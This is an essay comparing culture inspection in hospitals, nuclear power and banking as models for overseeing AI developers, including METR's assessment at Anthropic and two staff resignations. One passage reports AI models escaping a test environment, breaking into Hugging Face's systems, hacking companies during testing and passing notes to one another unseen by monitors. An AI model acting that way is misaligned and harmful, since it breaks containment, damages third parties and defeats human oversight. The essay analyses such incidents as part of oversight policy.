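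Problems in maternity and neonatal care at Leeds prompted an inspection of the trust's leadership in June 2025. Until then, the trust and its maternity units had held good ratings. In his response to the leadership rating, carried by Harrogate News, the interim chief executive acknowledged reports of racist behaviour and of staff who had suffered after raising concerns. He also said the trust needed a better balance between its finances and the quality of its services. An AI inspectorate could likewise examine a developer's leadership when problems emerge in one team. If a security team had ignored warnings, inspectors would want to know whether the team was unusual or had learned the habit from the company's leaders.

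All three trusts lost a good or outstanding rating. People write about such cases because inspectors found something, so these cases can't show how often an inspection finds nothing useful or misses a serious problem.

### Ten months at an AI developer

The CQC published King's College Hospital's rating on 15 July 2026, 300 days after its inspectors left the site. In that time, according to the trust's statement, *CQC publishes well-led inspection report* (2026), the trust had left the NHS programme for organisations in serious difficulty, and its staff survey results were among the five most improved in the country. A new chief executive, who had started in July, had to answer for the culture before he had had time to affect it.

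The report included some newer evidence, such as the 2025 staff survey, but the focus groups were still ten months old. The CQC was just as slow with several of the trust's services, which it inspected in April and May 2025 and reported on the following March, according to King's College Hospital's *CQC rates four services at Trust as 'Requires improvement'* (2026). It was much faster with emergency care and children's services. It inspected them in June, and King's College Hospital (2026) announced the new ratings on 28 August. A leadership report is longer and harder to write, but Leeds received one in three months.

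An AI developer can change a great deal in ten months. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). At that rate, ten months bring as much progress as twenty used to. If major models come out about every 110 days, the rating would appear two or three models late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

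If inspectors had visited OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026 and published their ratings in November, they would have missed several events between July and September alone. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing, and OpenAI paused training twice. Readers in November would reasonably have assumed that the ratings took these events into account.

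Culture usually changes more slowly than models do. King's survey results barely changed for four years, so a ten-month-old finding that staff were afraid of their managers might well still be true. But that fear would have more serious consequences if the staff were now working on much more powerful models.

Inspectors can act before they publish a report. At Newcastle, the CQC wrote to the trust about the culture in heart and chest surgery soon after the leadership inspection. By the time its report came out, it had also imposed conditions on the trust's registration, including monthly progress reports. An AI inspectorate could act early too, and could publish a short provisional grade within a few weeks and its full reasons later. That would help staff, customers and insurers, who would not see a private letter.

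### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's estimate came from one of the deepest outside examinations of an AI developer so far. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 140 person-days, while a typical pilot inspection of a hospital trust took about 90 days of fieldwork.

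To assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw a great deal of unpublished data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report that mentions the computing power used in each type of training, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing figures and employee surveys. However, as Lorica notes, it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

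The estimate relied mainly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

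Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's stated aim as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, since details of how Anthropic improves its training methods could help a less careful rival catch up, but Anthropic alone decided which information met that description.

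METR did negotiate some protection for readers. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of important evidence it had seen but could not discuss. A culture inspectorate should insist on at least these protections in any contract. It would also have less reason to accept redactions, because its evidence would rarely include trade secrets.

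The most useful result about culture came from comparing the public and private versions of one Anthropic document. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

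Although the public statement was not false, it left out a doubt that mattered because the company was close to a threshold in its own safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. No outsider could have noticed the difference in wording without seeing the private version. A culture inspector would then ask who chose the public wording and whether anybody had objected.

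METR was studying the speed of research, so its 15 interviews provide little evidence about whether employees are afraid to speak up. The employee surveys it saw don't show this either. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey about the use of AI models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

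METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which would have given some indication of the company's priorities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic abandoned the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a CQC inspector who had asked a trust for similar figures could have insisted on getting them.

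METR disclosed other weaknesses. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish information that is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic can require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI gave outside researchers several weeks of access to test how it monitors its AI agents, and they found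 gaps in the monitoring.

### Two resignations and the replies

While METR's team was at Anthropic, Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned publicly. He had spent three years working on the main stage of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views within a day (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

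*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that he agreed with Coxon and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His reply is hard to interpret as evidence about culture. Few companies have senior staff who would publicly agree with a departing critic, which suggests that Hubinger felt safe to speak. But it also suggests that people inside the company could see a grave problem and say so without the company having solved it.

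David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI was more directly about culture. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic in October, he called the company's culture "broken" and argued that it left too little room for care as it hurried from one launch to the next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response guaranteed periodic failures, and that these failures were growing as the models became more capable.

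OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices. It had also delayed a model's release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI's account and its critics' account could both be accurate, because a company can improve its safeguards and still launch too quickly, or delay one model after overruling its testers on earlier ones.

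Robinson's evidence deserves weight because he wrote 12 safety reports and must have seen many of the arguments behind them. But he saw them from one position and chose which to describe. People who were content with how OpenAI handled those launches had no reason to resign or write an essay, and those who agreed with him had good reason to stay quiet if they wanted to keep their jobs.

### What an inspector could establish

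An inspector could start by listing, for each of Robinson's 12 launches, the objections staff raised, who answered them, and whether the release date moved. The inspector could also compare early drafts of each safety report with the published version to see whether anyone had softened a warning. If managers had overruled testers on eight launches without giving a reason, Robinson's complaint would look well founded. If they had delayed five launches because testers objected, those delays would answer the complaint much better than a general statement from OpenAI about strengthening its practices.

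The inspector could also find out how many people shared Robinson's view. The view count on Coxon's post does not show how many of his former colleagues agreed with him. At King's, inspectors heard from 572 people, including many who had not thought of complaining to a regulator. An AI inspectorate that chose staff at random would hear from contented employees as well as angry ones.

Outsiders also can't judge dismissals. Bot Mutiny cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Outsiders can't check whether that was the real reason or whether the company was retaliating. An inspector could read the files, as the CQC did at Newcastle, and see whether the company had treated people who weren't critics the same way for similar leaks.

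Inspectors could also learn more from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. According to Gioino, the models had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. Inspectors rating the culture would want to know whether any employee had noticed the notes or objected to leaving the safeguards off, and what happened to any warning they gave.

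Coxon's main charge would be harder to assess. He objected to the race to build superintelligence, and a company could listen to every objector and still do what he considered reckless. Inspectors could not settle whether the company should be building such systems at all, but they could establish whether the board had discussed the danger, what evidence it had seen, and whether it knew that the company's head of alignment research thought there was no plan.

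## Culture oversight in nuclear power and banking, where firms are few

Nine AI developers are too few to test statistically whether a culture rating predicts disasters. Nuclear power and banking have a similar difficulty, because the United States has only 22 nuclear operators, Australia has four major banks, and serious accidents and collapses are rare. Inspectors have still judged the culture of such companies, and have done so in nuclear power for more than 40 years.

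### Grading a nuclear plant

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, paid mostly by its members. That is 17 people per member company, though many work on training or equipment problems.

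The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described a typical inspection as of about 2010. A third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one visit and could not come from the company being inspected. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks reviewing its findings. Inspectors watched control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and considered safety culture throughout the visit.

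INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews with lighter visits, for which it sends four people, or more if the plant has been doing badly.

INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the best plants have strong leaders, a habit of self-criticism and no tolerance for complacency, while leaders at plants with a 3 or 4 may not set high standards. The grade also reflects equipment and training, so it covers more than culture, as the CQC's leadership rating does. In about 2010, some 40% of plants had a 1, 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

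### How chief executives learn each other's grades

INPO tells the chief executive the grade privately after the visit and never officially releases it to the public, but it does share it with other chief executives. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, INPO's president gathers them in a private room at a conference each year, usually in November, and reveals the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honour one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

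This is the reputational pressure that Bevan and colleagues described in hospitals, but with a much smaller audience. These executives are a good audience because they understand the excuses and know that another company's accident could hurt their own. One of them told the commission that the meeting gets the industry's top level "focused on the poor performer". Unlike newspaper readers, they may also lend the poor performer staff.

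INPO keeps the grades confidential because its inspectors depend on frank conversations with plant staff, and it believes that people would hold back if outsiders could misuse what they said. Confidentiality also lets inspectors tell a chief executive about an impression they can't yet prove, such as that supervisors have stopped asking questions. The CQC could hardly publish such an impression, because the trust would challenge it as unsupported.

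The grades do not always stay secret. An electrical workers' union, IBEW Local 97 (2021), told its members in a public notice that one plant was "currently graded as an INPO 2". An inspectorate for AI developers should expect some grades to leak too, because the developers are few and have thousands of employees.

Secrecy also makes INPO's work hard to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has asked whether an organisation paid by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders can't test these criticisms by comparing INPO's grades with what later happened at each plant, a comparison researchers have made with the CQC's ratings.

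### The insurer and the regulator

INPO has no legal power to enter a plant or close one, but two other bodies make it hard for nuclear companies to ignore. One is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by nuclear companies, which covers damage to their plants. NEIL reads INPO's evaluations and charges less to insure sites with the best grades. It also requires its members to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, though nobody had tried to show equivalence when the commission reported. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix a serious problem. As of 2007 it had never needed to, but INPO said that suspension would limit the company's ability to get insurance.

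The NRC has more power than INPO. It licenses every reactor, inspects for compliance with federal rules and can order a shutdown. If INPO learns that a member has committed a reportable violation, it must make sure the NRC is told.

The most famous case is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep on duty. INPO arranged more inspections and wrote increasingly critical letters to the owner, Philadelphia Electric. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO called the plan seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

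Peach Bottom is usually cited as an example of INPO's influence, but it also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticized the company for more than two years before the shutdown, and the reactors stopped only when the government ordered it. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that persuasion was enough in other cases. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

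The Deepwater Horizon commission cites an example from finance of what can happen without a regulator's power. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly misjudged their exposure to a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

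### Whether INPO's method works

American nuclear plants have become much safer to work in and more reliable since INPO began. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 most had none, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. Because every operator joined INPO, there were no American plants outside it for comparison. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded only that INPO "does appear" to have helped.

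The figures still suggest a way to measure safety when disasters are rare. An emergency shutdown seldom hurts anyone, but it means something went wrong, and there were several hundred a year in the early 1980s. It is also hard to hide, because the plant stops producing electricity. INPO noticed a rise in shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and worked with operators to reverse it. AI developers have no equivalent yet, because their near misses are much easier to overlook or leave unrecorded.

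Some evidence also links culture itself to performance. INPO surveyed staff at 63 nuclear sites in 2010, and researchers from INPO and the NRC found modest correlations between the answers and some measures of each site's safety performance. This supports asking staff about culture, but the researchers didn't test the grades that INPO's inspectors give.

The worst known failure came in March 2002 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture and called the discovery a defining moment for the industry. INPO had been inspecting the plant about every two years while the damage grew, but outsiders can't easily find out how it graded the plant.

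A federal audit later found that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner a good performer. The same could happen with INPO, which makes lighter visits to its best plants.

INPO responded more thoroughly than most regulators do. It had managers at every American plant discuss the case, then sent inspectors to each plant to check what had changed. In 2004 the industry published eight principles of safety culture, which INPO added to its inspection standards the next year.

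The NRC also assesses each reactor every year and publishes the results. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the highest of five categories. INPO's private scale distinguished between plants much better, at least in 2010, when fewer than half had the top grade. The main reason is probably that the NRC checks whether plants meet federal requirements, while INPO judges whether they are excellent. The CQC publishes its ratings and still gives many poor ones, so publication doesn't have to make inspectors lenient.

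### International reviews without a grade

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, popularised the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. It has sent more than 200 review missions to nuclear plants since 1982. On each mission, experts from several countries usually stay for two to three weeks. The host can also request a safety culture assessment, in which specialists interview staff, hold focus groups and watch people at work.

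The IAEA's team writes recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice, but gives no grade. Some of the experts return about 18 months later to see what the plant has done. The report normally becomes public unless the host country objects.

These missions can go to countries that would never admit a foreign regulator, so they are a promising model for reviewing American and Chinese AI developers by one standard. But they go only where a government invites them. The host chooses the plant, so the worst plants may never get a visit, and it has months to prepare. The follow-up shows whether a plant carried out the team's recommendations, which is weaker evidence of better safety than a fall in accidents.

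### Psychologists at the Dutch central bank

The financial crisis of 2008 convinced De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, that it could not supervise banks by checking figures alone. A bank can report healthy profits while its directors are too afraid of the chief executive to question a bad acquisition. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* says its supervision needed to include "the people who pull the strings". DNB set up a department for this in 2010, and according to VoxEU it was the first supervisor to treat culture and behaviour as risks in their own right.

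DNB's examiners include organisational psychologists as well as bank supervisors. They read internal papers, survey staff and interview directors and managers. They also sit in on board meetings to see who speaks, who gets interrupted, and what happens when someone disagrees. A director can rehearse interview answers, but it is harder for a whole board to act out a debate it never normally has. The inspection of King's College Hospital showed that observation is not enough by itself.

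The examiners then tell the board what they saw and ask it to deal with the causes. DNB doesn't publish a grade, and confidentiality rules normally prevent it from publishing findings about a named bank. Dutch law requires banks to run their business in a controlled and ethical way, so DNB can order changes if a board refuses to act.

Assessing culture takes few people. FINSIA, an Australian professional body, reported that 13 experts had carried out about 100 assessments in eight years, or roughly one per expert per year. At that pace, a team of similar size could examine all nine leading AI developers annually. Most of the assessments found behaviour that could create risks, but this doesn't show how common such behaviour is. De Nederlandsche Bank has carried out examinations at 19 banks since 2015 and says it usually chose a bank because it already had concerns.

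De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) has changed its method with experience. *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* describes about 30 of its early examinations at banks, insurers and pension funds. Nuijts, who led the department from its start, writes in *The next step* that it also developed several versions of a tool for assessing an institution's "integrity climate" between 2014 and 2017. Nuijts told FINSIA that culture supervision was not a panacea.

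The evidence that culture oversight works at banks comes mostly from the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB). DNB (2023) reviewed more than a decade of its examinations and concluded that much had improved at banks but that directors still needed to spend more time reflecting on how they worked. DNB was judging the results of its own programme, and banks everywhere had come under pressure to reform after 2008.

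Two large Dutch banks also had serious failures while DNB was supervising culture. ING paid €775 million in 2018 to settle a case over weak controls on money laundering, and prosecutors said it had put business ahead of compliance. ABN AMRO paid €480 million in 2021 over similar failings. Because DNB's findings are confidential, the public can't tell whether its examiners warned either bank about the attitudes behind these failures or missed them.

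DNB's leaders disagree a little about how much to focus on culture. Steven Maijoor, its chair of supervision, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is "a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part". He thinks supervisors should concentrate on behaviour, which depends partly on governance. The same caution would help with AI developers, because an inspector can more easily defend a finding that nobody answered a warning than a finding that the company's values are poor.

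### One inquiry into one bank

In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest bank, after a series of scandals. One was a lawsuit accusing the bank of repeatedly breaking anti-money-laundering laws. APRA's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) Final Report* (2018) states that the inquiry's purpose was to examine how governance, culture and accountability had contributed to these incidents.

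APRA appointed three outsiders: John Laker, a former chair of APRA; Jillian Broadbent, an experienced company director; and Graeme Samuel, a former head of the competition regulator. They and their advisers read internal documents, interviewed directors, executives and staff, surveyed employees, and traced how the bank had handled particular problems. They sent APRA a progress report in January 2018 and a final report three months later. The whole inquiry took eight months, less time than the CQC took just to publish its report on King's.

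The panel gave the bank no grade. Its most quoted finding was that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of senior managers to growing risks (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank's Success \`Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds*, 2018). It described complacency "from the top down" and a bank desensitised to its failings with customers. SBS's *CBA 'fallen from grace', slammed by report* says the panel also found the bank insular. The panel thought senior people were so collegial and trusting that they seldom challenged one another. An inspector could easily mistake that collegiality for a good culture, especially at a young AI company whose leaders are old friends.

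In response to the report, APRA immediately made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion in capital, money from shareholders that a bank must keep to absorb losses. The bank also promised to carry out a plan covering all 35 of the panel's recommendations. It signed the promise as an enforceable undertaking, which meant APRA could ask a court to enforce it. An outside consultancy, Promontory, checked the bank's progress and published 13 reports. APRA began to reduce the capital requirement in November 2020, and Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced in October 2021 that it had completed the plan.

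This is good evidence that an inquiry can make a powerful company act, but weaker evidence that the culture improved, because Promontory mainly checked whether the bank had done what it promised. The panel also knew about the scandals before its inquiry began, and complacency is much easier to find after a failure than before one.

APRA then asked other large financial institutions to assess themselves against the panel's findings. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* distinguishes such self-assessments from intensive on-site reviews like DNB's. Westpac's experience shows why the difference matters. Westpac, another of the four major banks, completed its self-assessment in 2018. A year later the authorities accused it of about 23 million breaches of anti-money-laundering laws, and it paid a A$1.3 billion penalty.

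### Comparing the models with hospitals

| | CQC | INPO | DNB | APRA's inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 200 trusts | 22 operators with 95 reactors | 19 banks examined since 2015 | One bank, in a country with four major ones |
| Result | Public grade and report | Private grade, shared among chief executives | Private findings | Public findings without a grade |
| Inspectors | CQC staff and people from other trusts | INPO staff and people from other operators | Central bank staff, including psychologists | Three outsiders chosen by the regulator |
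| Legal backing | Powers of entry and control over registration | None of its own, but the NRC can close a plant | Banking law | Capital requirements and an enforceable undertaking |
| Outcome data | Deaths, falls, infections | Few accidents, but many shutdowns and other warning signs | Few collapses; fines and scandals | The incidents that prompted the inquiry |

AI developers most resemble nuclear operators in the harm they might cause, because one company's mistake could hurt many people who never dealt with it. In both industries the companies employ most of the experts. INPO therefore borrows inspectors from operators and pays its own staff salaries comparable to the industry's. AI developers would find it much harder to lend each other inspectors, because they don't trust one another with their plans.

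As businesses, AI developers resemble banks more than hospitals. They compete for the same customers and staff, keep valuable secrets and can make a great deal of money while a problem grows. In the Netherlands, officials from the central bank (DNB) inspect the banks, so no bank has to open its boardroom to a competitor. In all these organisations, including hospitals, junior staff may see a danger long before the board does.

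Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were greater and a few companies dominated the market. A public body is slow to expand, but that matters less if it has few companies to audit. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part in the most sensitive model tests and leave governance audits mainly to private auditors under public supervision. They studied how these systems are arranged and did not measure which work best.

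AI developers also lack the insurance pressure that supports INPO. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a law requiring them to insure against catastrophes, partly so that a mutual insurer like NEIL could demand good behaviour. Without such a law, the richest companies could go uninsured. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, a sum that Alphabet or Microsoft could pay without going bankrupt.

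### The case for private grades and public findings

INPO's private grades and APRA's public report without a grade both give reason to doubt the CQC's approach of publishing one-word ratings. Such ratings help patients who can't read 200 inspection reports, but anyone seriously interested in AI developers could read nine. A report can also show how two companies' faults differ when a grade might label both "requires improvement".

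A survey of the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig shows how a summary can hide the most important finding. Reviewers carried it out at the request of the rig's owner, Transocean, a few weeks before the rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. They judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", but 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

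The case for private grades depends on whether the people who see them can make a company change. Nuclear operators answer to other operators, an insurer and a regulator that can shut them down. An AI developer could ignore a bad private grade, because nobody who knew about it would have comparable power over the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for AI audits in general, in which boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full report and everyone else gets a summary or redacted version. This would protect staff's frank comments better than full publication would, while still giving the public the main conclusions.

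### Rivals without a shared fate

INPO works partly because a disaster at one nuclear plant threatens all the others. After Three Mile Island, the industry stopped expanding in the United States for more than three decades. A nuclear operator also gains little from a competitor's misfortune, since many American utilities have had local monopolies and electricity is much the same from any plant. Some utilities now compete, but INPO says they still share safety information.

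An AI developer can win a rival's customers within days if the rival's model causes a scandal. Developers do share some reputation, and Trout (2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage all of them. But Trout also describes a race for market share that could decide which developers survive. A developer that expects to lose may accept a risk to the whole industry, because it has little to lose if the industry suffers later.

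AI developers show some signs of common interest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test the most capable models before release. The American government also improvised rules twice in the summer of 2026, first over a model from Anthropic and then over one from OpenAI, so the companies can see that officials' fears spread from one developer to the next. The FINRA-style standards body that Lawfare discusses would give them a place to act on their common interest. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry-led schemes can make good use of the companies' expertise.

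Such a body would need to avoid lobbying. INPO does no public or legislative work to promote nuclear power, because it thinks this would undermine its credibility. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil companies and also lobbied on the companies' behalf, and people in the industry told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". The commission warned that oil companies might fear antitrust claims and the loss of trade secrets if they copied INPO. AI developers have both worries, and their technology changes much faster than reactor technology does.

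The nuclear operators were not united either until the Three Mile Island accident frightened them. Before the accident, each behaved like an "island unto itself", according to a history cited by the commission. They founded INPO within nine months of the accident. A serious accident might unite AI developers just as quickly, but a culture rating would then come too late to help prevent that accident.
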